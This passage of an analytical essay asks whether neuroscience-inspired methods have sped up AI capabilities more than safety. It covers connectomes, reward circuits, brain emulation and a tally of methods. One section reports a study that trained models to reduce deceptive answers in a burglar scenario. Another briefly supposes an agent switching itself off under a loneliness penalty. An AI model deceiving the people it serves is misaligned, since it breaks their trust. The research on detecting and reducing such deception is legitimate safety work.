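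K = cNᵇ

They put b, the exponent relating the number of neuron types to the number of neurons, below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. A region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.26 times as many types if b were 0.1, and 12.6 times as many if b were 1.1. Many copies of a few types suit a general learning algorithm, while many separate innate functions need many different types.

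Many of these cells control breathing or swallowing, so their variety alone doesn't show that they compute rewards. Stimulation experiments are better evidence. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which researchers made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular cell groups in the steering subsystem, and rare cases in which patients felt shame or despair when doctors stimulated these regions.

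Social drives are harder to explain than thirst. The genome can specify a reward for sugar because the tongue has receptors for it, but no receptor detects a friend's good fortune. People learn who their friends are, and the cortical connections that store this knowledge differ from person to person, so the genome can't specify which cortical cells an innate circuit should take input from. Byrnes wants to know how the steering subsystem produces social drives despite this, because engineers who wanted an AI to care about people might face the same problem.

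### Which part to understand first

Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem first and the cortex's learning algorithm much later, so that there is more time for safety research. If they understand the cortex first, he expects people to build AI with humanlike learning abilities before anyone knows how to give it a drive like compassion.

He says that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for AI work in the opposite order. They study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Within the steering subsystem, they look mainly at the parts that send signals to these regions, such as the dopamine cells. He thinks the cortex is also easier to understand, since it repeats similar circuitry over a large area, and that this makes the problem worse.

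This is his impression rather than a count, but the methods on the advocates' list fit it. Convolutional networks and sparse coding came from research on the visual cortex, and DeepMind compared experience replay to the hippocampus. None of the methods came from studying how the hypothalamus generates a drive.

### What a wiring diagram would reveal

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the connections between them. In 2023 Byrnes argued that better connectomes would help with the steering subsystem much more than with the cortex.

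A map of the cortex mostly records what the animal has learned. It resembles a file of a trained network's weights, from which an engineer could not tell that backpropagation had produced them. The engineer could work out the network's architecture from the file, and a map of the cortex likewise shows which kinds of cells connect. But Byrnes thinks small studies have already found most of these connection patterns, because the cortex has a repeating structure and thousands of papers describe it.

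Evolution specified much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so the wiring there reveals more about how the circuits work. Researchers know the hunger circuits fairly well because they matter for obesity, but have neglected most of the others. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that opposes much of this research, Byrnes roughly estimated that the steering subsystem has a few thousand distinct cell groups and that laboratories carefully characterize about ten a year. At that rate, characterizing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would not identify the cells responsible for compassion, but it could help researchers choose which groups to study first.

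The argument has several premises, and some of them depend on how people build powerful AI:

| Premise | If AI is not built like a brain |
|---|---|
| Innate circuits produce human social drives | Unaffected |
| Maps reveal these circuits better than they reveal how the cortex learns | Unaffected |
| Understanding the cortex would bring powerful AI closer | Probably fails |
| Designers will need a reward function like the brain's | Fails, or becomes much weaker |
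| The results will come in time to use | Depends on when powerful AI arrives |

Byrnes expects powerful AI to use model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of the world and uses it to plan for reward. He thinks the brain does this too. In *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, a talk on AI safety, he conceded that his ideas may not be so useful if AI turns out differently.

Today's leading systems only partly fit his description. Developers train language models with rewards, but only after the models have learned from human writing what kindness and friendship are. A developer can refer to these concepts in words, which the genome can't do. In the 2026 discussion, Byrnes described language models as virtuosos at applying existing knowledge, which he distinguished from figuring out something new. The models' recent progress makes that distinction harder to maintain.

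If he is wrong about the kind of AI that is coming, the connectome loses most of its value for safety. But work on the cortex also becomes less dangerous, so his reason for caring which comes first no longer applies.

Timing is also a problem. In 2023 Byrnes thought it reasonable to hope for whole human connectomes in the 2030s if all went well. By 2026 he was suggesting a basic connectome by about 2040, or 2050 or later with less money. He also thought powerful AI was more likely than not to arrive within 20 years. On these estimates the connectome could easily come too late, especially since researchers would need years to interpret it. He replies that work with such a long lead time has to start early to help at all.

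### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, turned the idea into a request to Congress for $150 million over five years. IFP, a think tank in Washington, published it in a collection of projects meant to prepare the world for advanced AI. The money would pay for connectomes of five brains, from animals with contrasting social behaviour:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse;
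- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs;
- a tree shrew, which is closer to primates and highly territorial;
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies.

Marblestone and Payne hope that comparing these brains will show which reward circuits mammals share and which vary with their social lives. Safety researchers could then model an AI's motivations on these circuits. Marblestone and Payne argue that current training methods, such as RLHF, shape a model's behaviour but may leave its internal goals unchanged.

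The project would release a pilot map of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, in its first year and a map of a complete male mouse brain by the end of the second. Electron microscopy would make this very expensive because people have to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron by hand. Marblestone and Payne instead plan to expand the tissue chemically, so that faster light microscopes can resolve fine detail, and to label neurons with combinations of proteins that act as barcodes. They estimate that a map once expected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost about $30 million.

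They know this technology well, but they also have a stake in its success. One co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up the kind of organizations they want Congress to fund, and the other runs E11 Bio, a Convergent project developing the method.

The proposal also promises benefits unrelated to safety. Marblestone and Payne say the maps could provide a wiring template for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips, which copy features of the brain, and that the project would train students in brain-inspired AI engineering. Its last year includes a workshop with military and intelligence research agencies to plan such spin-offs. Other researchers who map brains have similar hopes. Truckenbrodt proposes using molecular maps of the brain as blueprints for new computing architectures, and expects these to make computation orders of magnitude more efficient. Jain and Lichtman (2026) want to combine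 connectomics and AI to produce predictive simulations of neural circuits.

Such promises may be partly salesmanship, but a funder who counts the project's wider benefits should also count cheaper AI computation as a drawback. If the chips worked, they would speed up the AI that the reward circuits were meant to make safe.

In July 2026 the White House science office recommended "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping mammalian brains. The stated benefits include finding the circuits involved in depression, addiction and autism, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*. Several neuroscientists told the magazine they feared the project would take money from basic research. If governments pay for the maps for medical reasons, a safety funder could spend its own money on interpreting the hypothalamus and brainstem.

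### Whole and partial emulation

Byrnes also supported connectomics because it might make whole brain emulation possible. A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Such a program would have human values from the start. If it could also think faster than people and improve itself, it might help humanity deal with more alien kinds of AI.

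In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that research on brain emulation might instead lead to neuromorphic AI, here meaning AI assembled from partly understood pieces of the brain, and that this might be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Even successful emulations would probably go on to build other AI, so people would face two dangerous transitions. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on the book, adds that an emulation could be humanlike at some tasks and alien in other ways. It also cites a survey in which none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI researchers chose emulation as a main route to human-level AI, while 46% of another group did.

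The order of research matters here too. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. Byrnes expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brainlike AI. But he argues that if human connectomes had already been mapped by then, emulation might follow soon after instead of many years later.

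Benson-Tilsen agrees that a faithful emulation would be very valuable, and still thinks that research aimed at one is harmful by default. The argument runs as follows:

1. A brain has many components that are hard to reproduce, from the electrical behaviour of neurons to the slow chemical changes involved in learning. Researchers will solve some of these problems long before others.
2. They will therefore produce partial emulations first. A partial emulation might be a patch of cortex, or just an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron.
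3. AI companies are better than anyone else at turning pieces of intelligence into products, so they will take whatever is useful.
4. Human values depend on many details of the brain, and a partial emulation will lack some of them. It can add to an AI's abilities without making the AI any more humane.

Researchers might take a shortcut by using machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would make things worse, because it is easier to train a component to be useful than to make it work as it does in a person. The result might behave like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge. A project could try to keep its intermediate results secret, but he considers this implausible for such a large and long effort.

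On this view the research does harm at every stage until it almost completely succeeds. Suppose the chance of complete success is p, the net benefit of success is B, and the harm from stopping partway is H. The research is worthwhile only if

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H)

If success would do four times as much good as partial success would do harm, p has to be above 20%. Past attempts suggest a much lower figure for any one project. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, repeats the critics' complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm. The Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a rodent brain in 2005, and the EU's Human Brain Project took over some of its goals in 2013. Neither produced a working emulation of a rodent brain. But Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that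 the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. Those emulations would not have human values, so by Benson-Tilsen's argument they would be harmful partial successes.

One commenter replied that AI companies are already increasing capabilities without help from the brain, so leaks from emulation research would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that emulation can rescue people only if the human brain has important abilities that AI lacks, and that copying those abilities into a computer would give AI companies something new. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulation as a rescue plan, but it is less convincing as a prediction that partial emulations will be dangerous, because they may contain nothing that companies lack.

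The earlier sections don't settle the question. Benson-Tilsen also has the impression that few ideas have moved from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet. That could be right, but it means the past record can't be used as evidence against the theory.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a different reason to reject investment in emulation before powerful AI arrives: it would achieve little. Its simple estimate for a $100 million investment is a risk reduction of 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. Most of that benefit depends on a worldwide pause in AI development that gives emulation time to mature.

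### Is connectomics an exception?

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Benson-Tilsen makes a tentative exception for connectomics that doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm, and believes "a little bit" that it could be a net benefit. Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at emulating people would be dangerous.

Byrnes agreed that some people who risk speeding up AI for the sake of safety have argued badly. Some of them publish ideas that are necessary for building powerful AI, so somebody else would have published them anyway. Reward functions for social drives are different because a company can build a very capable system without them, so they may never be developed unless someone works on them deliberately.

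Benson-Tilsen thought this work was probably safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, but he thought that for the same reason it probably won't explain what happens to a mind's values when the mind rethinks and modifies itself. He also distrusted the argument that speeding up AI a little is justified for the sake of safety, because people have often made it and grantmakers failed to foresee the harm. He compared the situation to a used-car lot with a good car that the buyer can't identify. Byrnes called this an overreaction and said that people still have to examine each case.

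They also disagreed about the risk of publishing a mouse connectome. Benson-Tilsen feared that it would make it easier to build a partial emulation, enlarge its cortex and train it. Byrnes, who had some role in creating Marblestone and Payne's proposal, replied that a connectome is a snapshot and doesn't show how learning changes the brain.

Byrnes has the stronger case for the hypothalamus and brainstem, but Marblestone and Payne propose to map whole brains and publish everything. A project that started with the steering subsystem would provide much of the safety benefit and reveal less about the cortex. Some risk would remain, because the microscopes and software it developed would work equally well on the cortex.

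### Evidence from worms, flies and mice

The fruit fly offers the best evidence that maps can explain innate behaviour. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues made a simple simulation from it. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i to

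wᵢⱼ = k · sⱼ · nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and k is the same for the whole brain. When the researchers activated the cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted cells that a fly needs to start feeding. It helped that they already knew which cells detect sugar and which move the mouthparts, whereas nobody has a comparable list of inputs and outputs for compassion.

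In 2025 Stuart Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system and compared it with the female's. Roughly 5% of the neurons in the male's central brain were either unique to males or different from their female counterparts, and some of these belong to known courtship circuits. Marblestone and Payne want to make this kind of comparison in mammals, and in flies it did identify circuits for a social drive. But a vole and a mole-rat differ in thousands of ways, most of them unrelated to cooperation, whereas male and female flies of one species differ in few. With one brain per species, it would also be hard to tell a species difference from an individual one.

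Maps of connections also leave a lot out. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in *C. elegans* one at a time and found that the wiring diagram was a poor guide to how signals spread. One reason is that neurons release molecules that can affect cells they have no synapse with. The hypothalamus depends heavily on such molecules.

Social behavior in voles depends on the brain's receptors as well as its wiring. In 1992 Thomas Insel and Lawrence Shapiro found that prairie voles and the less sociable montane voles have receptors for the hormone oxytocin in different parts of the brain. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues increased the number of receptors for a related hormone, vasopressin, in part of the forebrain of normally promiscuous meadow voles, and the males then preferred a familiar partner. Receptors don't fully explain pairing either, since Kristen Berendzen and colleagues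 reported in 2023 that prairie voles without the oxytocin receptor still form pairs. Marblestone and Payne plan to label cell types and major neurotransmitters, which would help, but Byrnes would like data on receptors too. He also suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which would make voles and mole-rats doubtful models.

The largest test of what a cortical map does for AI is a project, partly funded by IARPA, to map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. By 2025 researchers had mapped more than 500 million synapses in it and recorded the activity of over 70,000 of its neurons. One finding was that neurons with similar responses tend to connect with each other. IARPA had wanted new AI algorithms, but the clearest benefit to AI so far is the small gain in robustness that Li and colleagues got from recordings of activity, not from the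 wiring. This supports Byrnes's claim that a snapshot of the cortex reveals little about learning. Maps made before and after animals learn something might reveal more.

Researchers have also begun filling in missing details with machine learning, as Benson-Tilsen feared. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained the cells' unknown properties on a motion-detection task. The network agreed with findings from 26 earlier studies. It was useful for understanding flies, but engineers already had better ways to detect motion.

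### From circuits to a reward function

Even with a good map and plenty of recordings, researchers would have to infer what the brain rewards. Mineault and colleagues include this among their proposals for safety, but they doubt that the data will easily reveal it.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. A mouse that always chooses to be with its companions might get a reward of 1 for every moment in company and 0 when alone, or 0 in company and −1 when alone. The two versions differ by a constant, so they lead to the same choices as long as those choices don't affect how long the mouse lives. The bonus that stopped the bicycle program from circling causes the same ambiguity. Since it never changes which behaviour is best, nobody can detect it by watching an agent that behaves optimally.

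The difference could matter in an AI that can switch itself off and receive a reward of 0 from then on. An agent rewarded for company would never have a reason to switch itself off, while one penalized for loneliness would do so if it expected to be alone.

Recordings from the right cells can provide evidence that behaviour can't. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described two groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus, one active while a mouse was isolated and the other when it rejoined its companions. This suggests that mice have separate signals for loneliness and reunion. The researchers made this progress on a social drive without a connectome of the whole brain.

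But the brain's reward function may not be worth copying. Chen and Macosko describe how innate drives go wrong when circumstances change. Caribou time their migration by day length, but a warming climate has shifted when the plants they eat grow. People have similar trouble with processed sugar and social media. An AI would face conditions even further from those in which human drives evolved. Its designers would also presumably want to leave out drives such as aggression.

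Some innate drives would also add capability. Chen and Macosko place curiosity in the steering subsystem along with compassion. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues gave an agent a form of curiosity by rewarding it for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict, and the agent beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that most earlier agents had played badly. Byrnes's claim that reward functions hardly matter for capabilities is therefore more plausible for compassion than for the steering subsystem as a whole.

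### Training models with social drives

The closest published attempt to put a social drive from brain research into a language model may be self-other overlap. *Understanding Neural Design Principles of Social Instincts*, an entry in a catalogue of research needs, lists it next to Byrnes's work. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio started from brain scans suggesting that very altruistic people respond to another person's pain much as they do to their own. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they referred to the model or to somebody else, and trained it to reduce

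L = |a_self − a_other|²

where a_self and a_other are the model's internal activity on the two prompts.

In the test, a burglar asks the model which room to go to, and the model has a reason to send him to the one with the cheap object. The training cut deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a small Mistral model and from 100% to 9.3% in a larger Gemma model, with little loss of general ability. The effect is large, but the test is narrow, and an honest answer in it helps the burglar. The drop in deception may show that the model has become less able to separate its own point of view from another's, which isn't the same as caring about the other person.

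The method also differs from Byrnes's approach because it copies a pattern seen in brain scans, whereas he wants to understand the innate circuits that make people care in the first place. According to a summary of his revised series in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he now prioritizes designing reward functions alongside reverse-engineering human social instincts. Researchers can start on that design work with existing AI systems, before anyone has mapped a mammal's brain.

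### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did a brain finding come first and shape the method?** Yes, for self-other overlap. Reward functions copied from the steering subsystem are still mostly a proposal.
2. **How much later would the method have come without it?** Nobody could copy the brain's social drives without neuroscience, so the dependence would be complete if the idea worked. Engineers might find other ways to make AI care about people.
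3. **What capability followed?** Very little from the maps so far. Brain-inspired chips and partial emulations could change that.
4. **What safety work followed, and did it need the neuroscience?** A detailed research programme and some small experiments with language models. The programme needs neuroscience more than any other safety work covered here, but it has yet to make a leading AI system safer.

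## Adding up the record

The table below has a row for each case and a column for each of the four questions. The last column includes only safety work that researchers would have done worse without neuroscience.

| Method | Did a brain finding come first and shape it? | Delay without it | Capability that followed | Safety work that needed neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Yes, the layered plan | A few years at first, less by 2012 | Accurate image recognition | Almost none |
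| TD learning | No, but animal behaviour did | About five years without psychology, none without brain recordings | Expert game play, some training of language models | None |
| Glimpse models | Yes | Perhaps years | Very little | None |
| Transformer attention | Probably not | None | Large language models | None |
| Experience replay | No | None | The Atari agent | None |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Yes, though statistics supplied the formula | A year or two | Very little | Removing unwanted content from image generators |
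| Brain-based vision defences | Yes | Might not exist | Very little | Protection, mostly against weak attacks |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, by way of machine learning | Up to a year | Very little | Some audits and discoveries |
| Probes and activation patching | No | None | Very little | None |
| Reward circuits and connectomes | Yes | Would not exist | Very little so far | A research programme and small experiments |

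In both capabilities and safety, the most influential methods would mostly have arrived at about the same time without neuroscience, and the methods that depended most on it have had little effect. Convolutional networks come closest to being an exception.

Adding up the record requires judging how much each method matters and how much of it to credit to neuroscience. A simple count of methods is of little use because it gives elastic weight consolidation the same weight as attention. Researchers disagree widely about how much credit neuroscience deserves.

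### Driver or loose inspiration?

Zador and colleagues call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a history of the field, describes neuroscience and AI as speeding each other up. Gershman argues that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

His argument goes beyond convolutional networks and TD learning. He thinks nobody can find a computational principle in a set of recordings without knowing what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists have usually got that knowledge from other fields. Claude Shannon's information theory inspired the idea that the senses encode the world efficiently. Statistical mechanics inspired models of memory, and statistical decision theory inspired models of how the brain weighs evidence before a choice.

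This seems right about much of modern neuroscience, but Hubel and Wiesel are a counterexample. They had no mathematical theory of vision, and the wiring scheme that Fukushima borrowed came from their recordings.

Zador and colleagues concede that exchange between neuroscience and AI is much rarer than it used to be, and that AI often draws on brain findings that are decades old. They blame a shortage of people trained in both fields, and suggest that this might explain the long gap between Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries and the success of convolutional networks. But the neocognitron existed by 1980, and more neuroscience training would not have given engineers the learning method, data and computing power they still lacked.

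Zador and colleagues also wrote that AI would quite likely need new inspiration from natural intelligence to overcome its weaknesses, and that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, mainly through larger training runs and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, neither of which needed a new finding about the brain. Zador and colleagues may still be right about physical skill. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which, for example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam the way a real one does.

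### Using the brain as a check

Gershman would rather use neuroscience to check ideas than to find them. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, this convergence is a clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building humanlike intelligence. He says convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient, and helps most when the usual benchmarks can't distinguish between candidate algorithms. This resembles what Hassabis and colleagues call validation, but they also wanted neuroscience to inspire new ideas.

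This check would have favoured TD learning, but it would have counted against backpropagation. To train a layer, backpropagation computes its error signal δₗ from the error signal of the next layer:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(zₗ)

Here zₗ is the layer's weighted sums, f′ is the slope of the function f, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Wₗ₊₁ᵀ contains the same weights that carry activity forward to the next layer, but uses them to carry errors back. Synapses generally carry signals one way, so the backward path would need its own exact copy of the forward weights. Etter gives this as one of several reasons to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation.

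Feedback alignment avoids the copy by replacing Wₗ₊₁ᵀ with a fixed matrix of random numbers. The forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback points in a useful direction. Etter reports that some related methods come close to backpropagation's accuracy on image tasks, but that backpropagation is still the state of the art.

Transformers would also have done poorly on this check, because nobody knew of a brain circuit that scores every pair of words in a text. An engineer who relied on convergence in 2017 would therefore have given low ratings to the two methods that language models now depend on most.

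### Less blame and less hope

If Gershman is mostly right, neuroscience can't be blamed much for speeding up AI, but its advocates also lose their best evidence that the brain is a rich source of methods, including ones for safety. They can't easily argue both that neuroscience drove AI progress and that funding more of it would hardly affect capabilities.

One fairly good reason to expect safety to be different is that some safety problems have no clear test of success. Gershman writes that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem engineers are paid to solve. Engineers can test whether a program wins at Go, so they can make progress without knowing how a human player's brain works. In those safety problems, the target is something about people, such as what they would see in a doctored photograph or what it means to care about somebody. Neuroscience might help define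 that target, which is roughly what Byrnes hopes for.

So far, researchers have mostly got that information more cheaply, by asking people to compare pictures or answers.

### How little safety research there was

Safety was a tiny field when most of these methods appeared, so almost anything that contributed to AI, including graphics cards, would have done more for capabilities than for safety.

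Safety makes up a tiny share of AI research, though how tiny depends on the definition of safety. *How we define AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, says there are no widely accepted standards for what counts. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, the Observatory put safety at about 2% of AI research. The figure was 5% for papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% for Chinese research.

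A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, uses a narrower definition that leaves out fairness, truthfulness and most work on reliability. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. The count excludes blog posts and company reports, where much safety research appears.

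Suppose a field's share of papers about safety were always ten times that of AI research in general. On these figures, 3% of its papers would have been about safety in 2019 and 83% in 2026. The field would appear to have neglected safety in 2019 and focused on it in 2026, even though its emphasis relative to the rest of AI research hadn't changed. Most of the methods in the table date from before 2019.

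Paper counts are also weak evidence of the research's effects. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a similar study of AI companies, warns at the start that its measurements may have only a dubious connection to what its author wants to know.

The fairer comparison is with AI research that doesn't draw on neuroscience. For capabilities, that research includes graphics cards, huge datasets and training ever larger models; for safety, it includes adversarial training, activation patching, probes and most of RLHF. Both sets of methods have had more effect than their brain-inspired counterparts. It isn't obvious that neuroscience has favoured capabilities more than the rest of AI has, and it may have favoured them less. Interpretability and adversarial robustness, the two areas of safety that have borrowed most from neuroscience, account for 955 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference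 count, or 41%, though most of those papers probably don't draw on neuroscience.

The artificial neuron complicates this comparison. McCulloch and Pitts based it on real neurons, so anyone who credits neuroscience with it can also credit neuroscience with nearly all of modern AI and modern safety research, which studies the same networks. Neuroscience's balance between capabilities and safety would then be the same as that of AI as a whole.

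### Projects that the advocates leave out

The advocates' list contains only successes. Etter acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build findings about the brain into AI, and suggests that the failures often reflect how little people understand about biology. That may be true of some of them. But if advocates explain every failure this way and credit the brain with every success, no result could count against the brain as a source of ideas.

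The European Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and received €607 million. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it did not. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a member of the project. The article also reports that the project produced detailed brain maps and personalized brain models that doctors are testing in epilepsy surgery.

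An expert panel that assessed the project for the European Commission was much more positive. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) counted more than 3,000 publications and 12 spin-off companies, and praised "remarkable advances" in brain-inspired computing, robotics and AI. Their highlights include two neuromorphic machines and vision models that react quickly and use little energy. This may be good research, but leading AI systems don't run on those machines or use those models. The project did more for neuroscience and medicine than for AI.

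**Neuromorphic chips** are attractive because they could use less energy. Zador and colleagues note that a human brain uses about 20 watts, while training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. Many neuromorphic chips copy the brain by sending brief pulses only when there is something to send.

Neuromorphic chips have often depended on methods from ordinary AI. IBM demonstrated its TrueNorth chip by running a deep network that classified images, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. The chips have also not always been the best machines for simulating brains. In *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, Knight and Nowotny (2018) simulated a model of the cortex on ordinary graphics cards faster and with less energy than others had on neuromorphic hardware.

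Kudithipudi and co-authors (2025) wrote in a *Nature* review that important problems remain at every level of neuromorphic computing, from hardware to software. According to TechTarget, nobody has shown a compelling high-volume use in which neuromorphic chips beat the alternatives. In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, Muir and Sheik (2025) admit to "several false starts" but now expect widespread adoption. They work at SynSense, which sells such chips. They base their forecast partly on gradient-based training, an advance that came from deep learning.

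**Numenta and Vicarious.** Jeff Hawkins, inventor of the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build AI on a theory of the cortex. Dileep George, another co-founder, left to start Vicarious in 2010. In 2017 Vicarious published a vision model based partly on the visual cortex. After training on very few examples, it solved the distorted-text puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The result was impressive, but the field did not adopt the model. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Vicarious in 2022. Numenta's theory still has followers, but the leading language models don't use it.

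Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design its developers compared to the way the brain works at several speeds. They reported that the model, with only 27 million parameters, scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) called it a potentially "transformative advancement".

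ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on puzzles that its designers had not seen, which is still impressive for its size. The testers then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM's score, even though it used less computation and nobody had tuned it.

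Most of the benefit came from an outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back into itself and revises it. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. A defender could credit this loop to neuroscience too, since feedback loops are common in the brain, but ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, already had such a loop and a learned rule for when to stop.

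*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) likewise treats the two modules as inessential. It raised the model's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9% with other methods.

Such projects added almost nothing to either capabilities or safety, so counting them lowers the average return on brain-inspired research but hardly changes the ratio of capability to safety gains. It does make the comparison fairer, because the capability cases came from a list of successes, while the safety cases include a defence that attackers broke and autoencoders that disappointed their developers. With the failures included, modest results look normal for both capabilities and safety.

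### What AI researchers cite

Citations are a way to look for influence without relying on anyone's list. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined papers from 1950 onwards and found that early AI researchers often cited fields such as philosophy, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. *evolution of AI*, a summary on a co-author's website, mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), a blog post about the same data, says that psychology's share peaked in the mid-1960s and fell until 1990.

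Sutton published his analysis of TD learning in 1988, near the end of that decline. So an important method can draw heavily on psychology even while most researchers in the field ignore psychology. A reader of the blog post compared the field to aircraft research, which presumably cited fewer bird studies after the Wright brothers.

Newer figures cover natural language processing, the field that produced the transformer. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed about 3.1 million citations from 77,000 papers. Computer science received 81.8% of them, linguistics 7.6% and psychology 2.6%. They measured the diversity of the citations with

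D = 1 − Σ p²

where p is each field's share, so D is 0 if every citation goes to one field. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. Computer science accounts for almost all of this low value. Its share had reached 83% by 2020, and 1 − 0.83² is already 0.31.

Psychology accounts for a growing share of the citations that go outside computer science. Wahle and colleagues think this is because more language programs deal with emotion, behaviour and well-being. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,006 recent papers on language models and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite, and identified several common ways AI researchers misapply psychology. Such citations don't show that psychology has changed how models learn.

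None of these studies gives a separate figure for neuroscience, so they bear mainly on the wide definition that includes psychology. Citations can also overstate influence, as when DeepMind invoked the hippocampus after experience replay already worked, or understate it, as when Bengio knew of brain research that the translation paper didn't cite. Still, citations this lopsided fit Gershman's account of recent AI better than the claim that neuroscience was an essential driver.

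### A total with invented numbers

To see what a total depends on, suppose that neuroscience brought method i forward by tᵢ years, and that each year was worth cᵢ points of capability and sᵢ points of safety. Then

C = Σ tᵢcᵢ and S = Σ tᵢsᵢ

**Every number in the next table is invented.** The years roughly follow the estimates for each method, except that attention is credited with three months, which gives neuroscience the benefit of the doubt. The entry for interpretability includes work by people who trained as neuroscientists. The table omits reward circuits because they have produced so little yet.

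| Method | Years earlier | Capability per year | Safety per year | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| TD learning | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | 2 |
| Transformer attention | 0.25 | 200 | 8 | 50 | 2 |
| Experience replay | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brain-based vision defences | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
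| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| **Total** | | | | **92** | **20** |

The ratio of capability to safety is 92/20, or 4.6. Attention supplies more than half of the capability total, and interpretability supplies more than half of the safety total, so most of the result rests on two disputed entries. Here is what happens if attention gets no credit, or if interpretability gets only a quarter of its credit:

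| Attention | Interpretability | Capability | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Full credit | 92 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Three months | A quarter | 91.25 | 11 | 8.3 |
| No credit | Full credit | 42 | 18 | 2.3 |
| No credit | A quarter | 41.25 | 9 | 4.6 |

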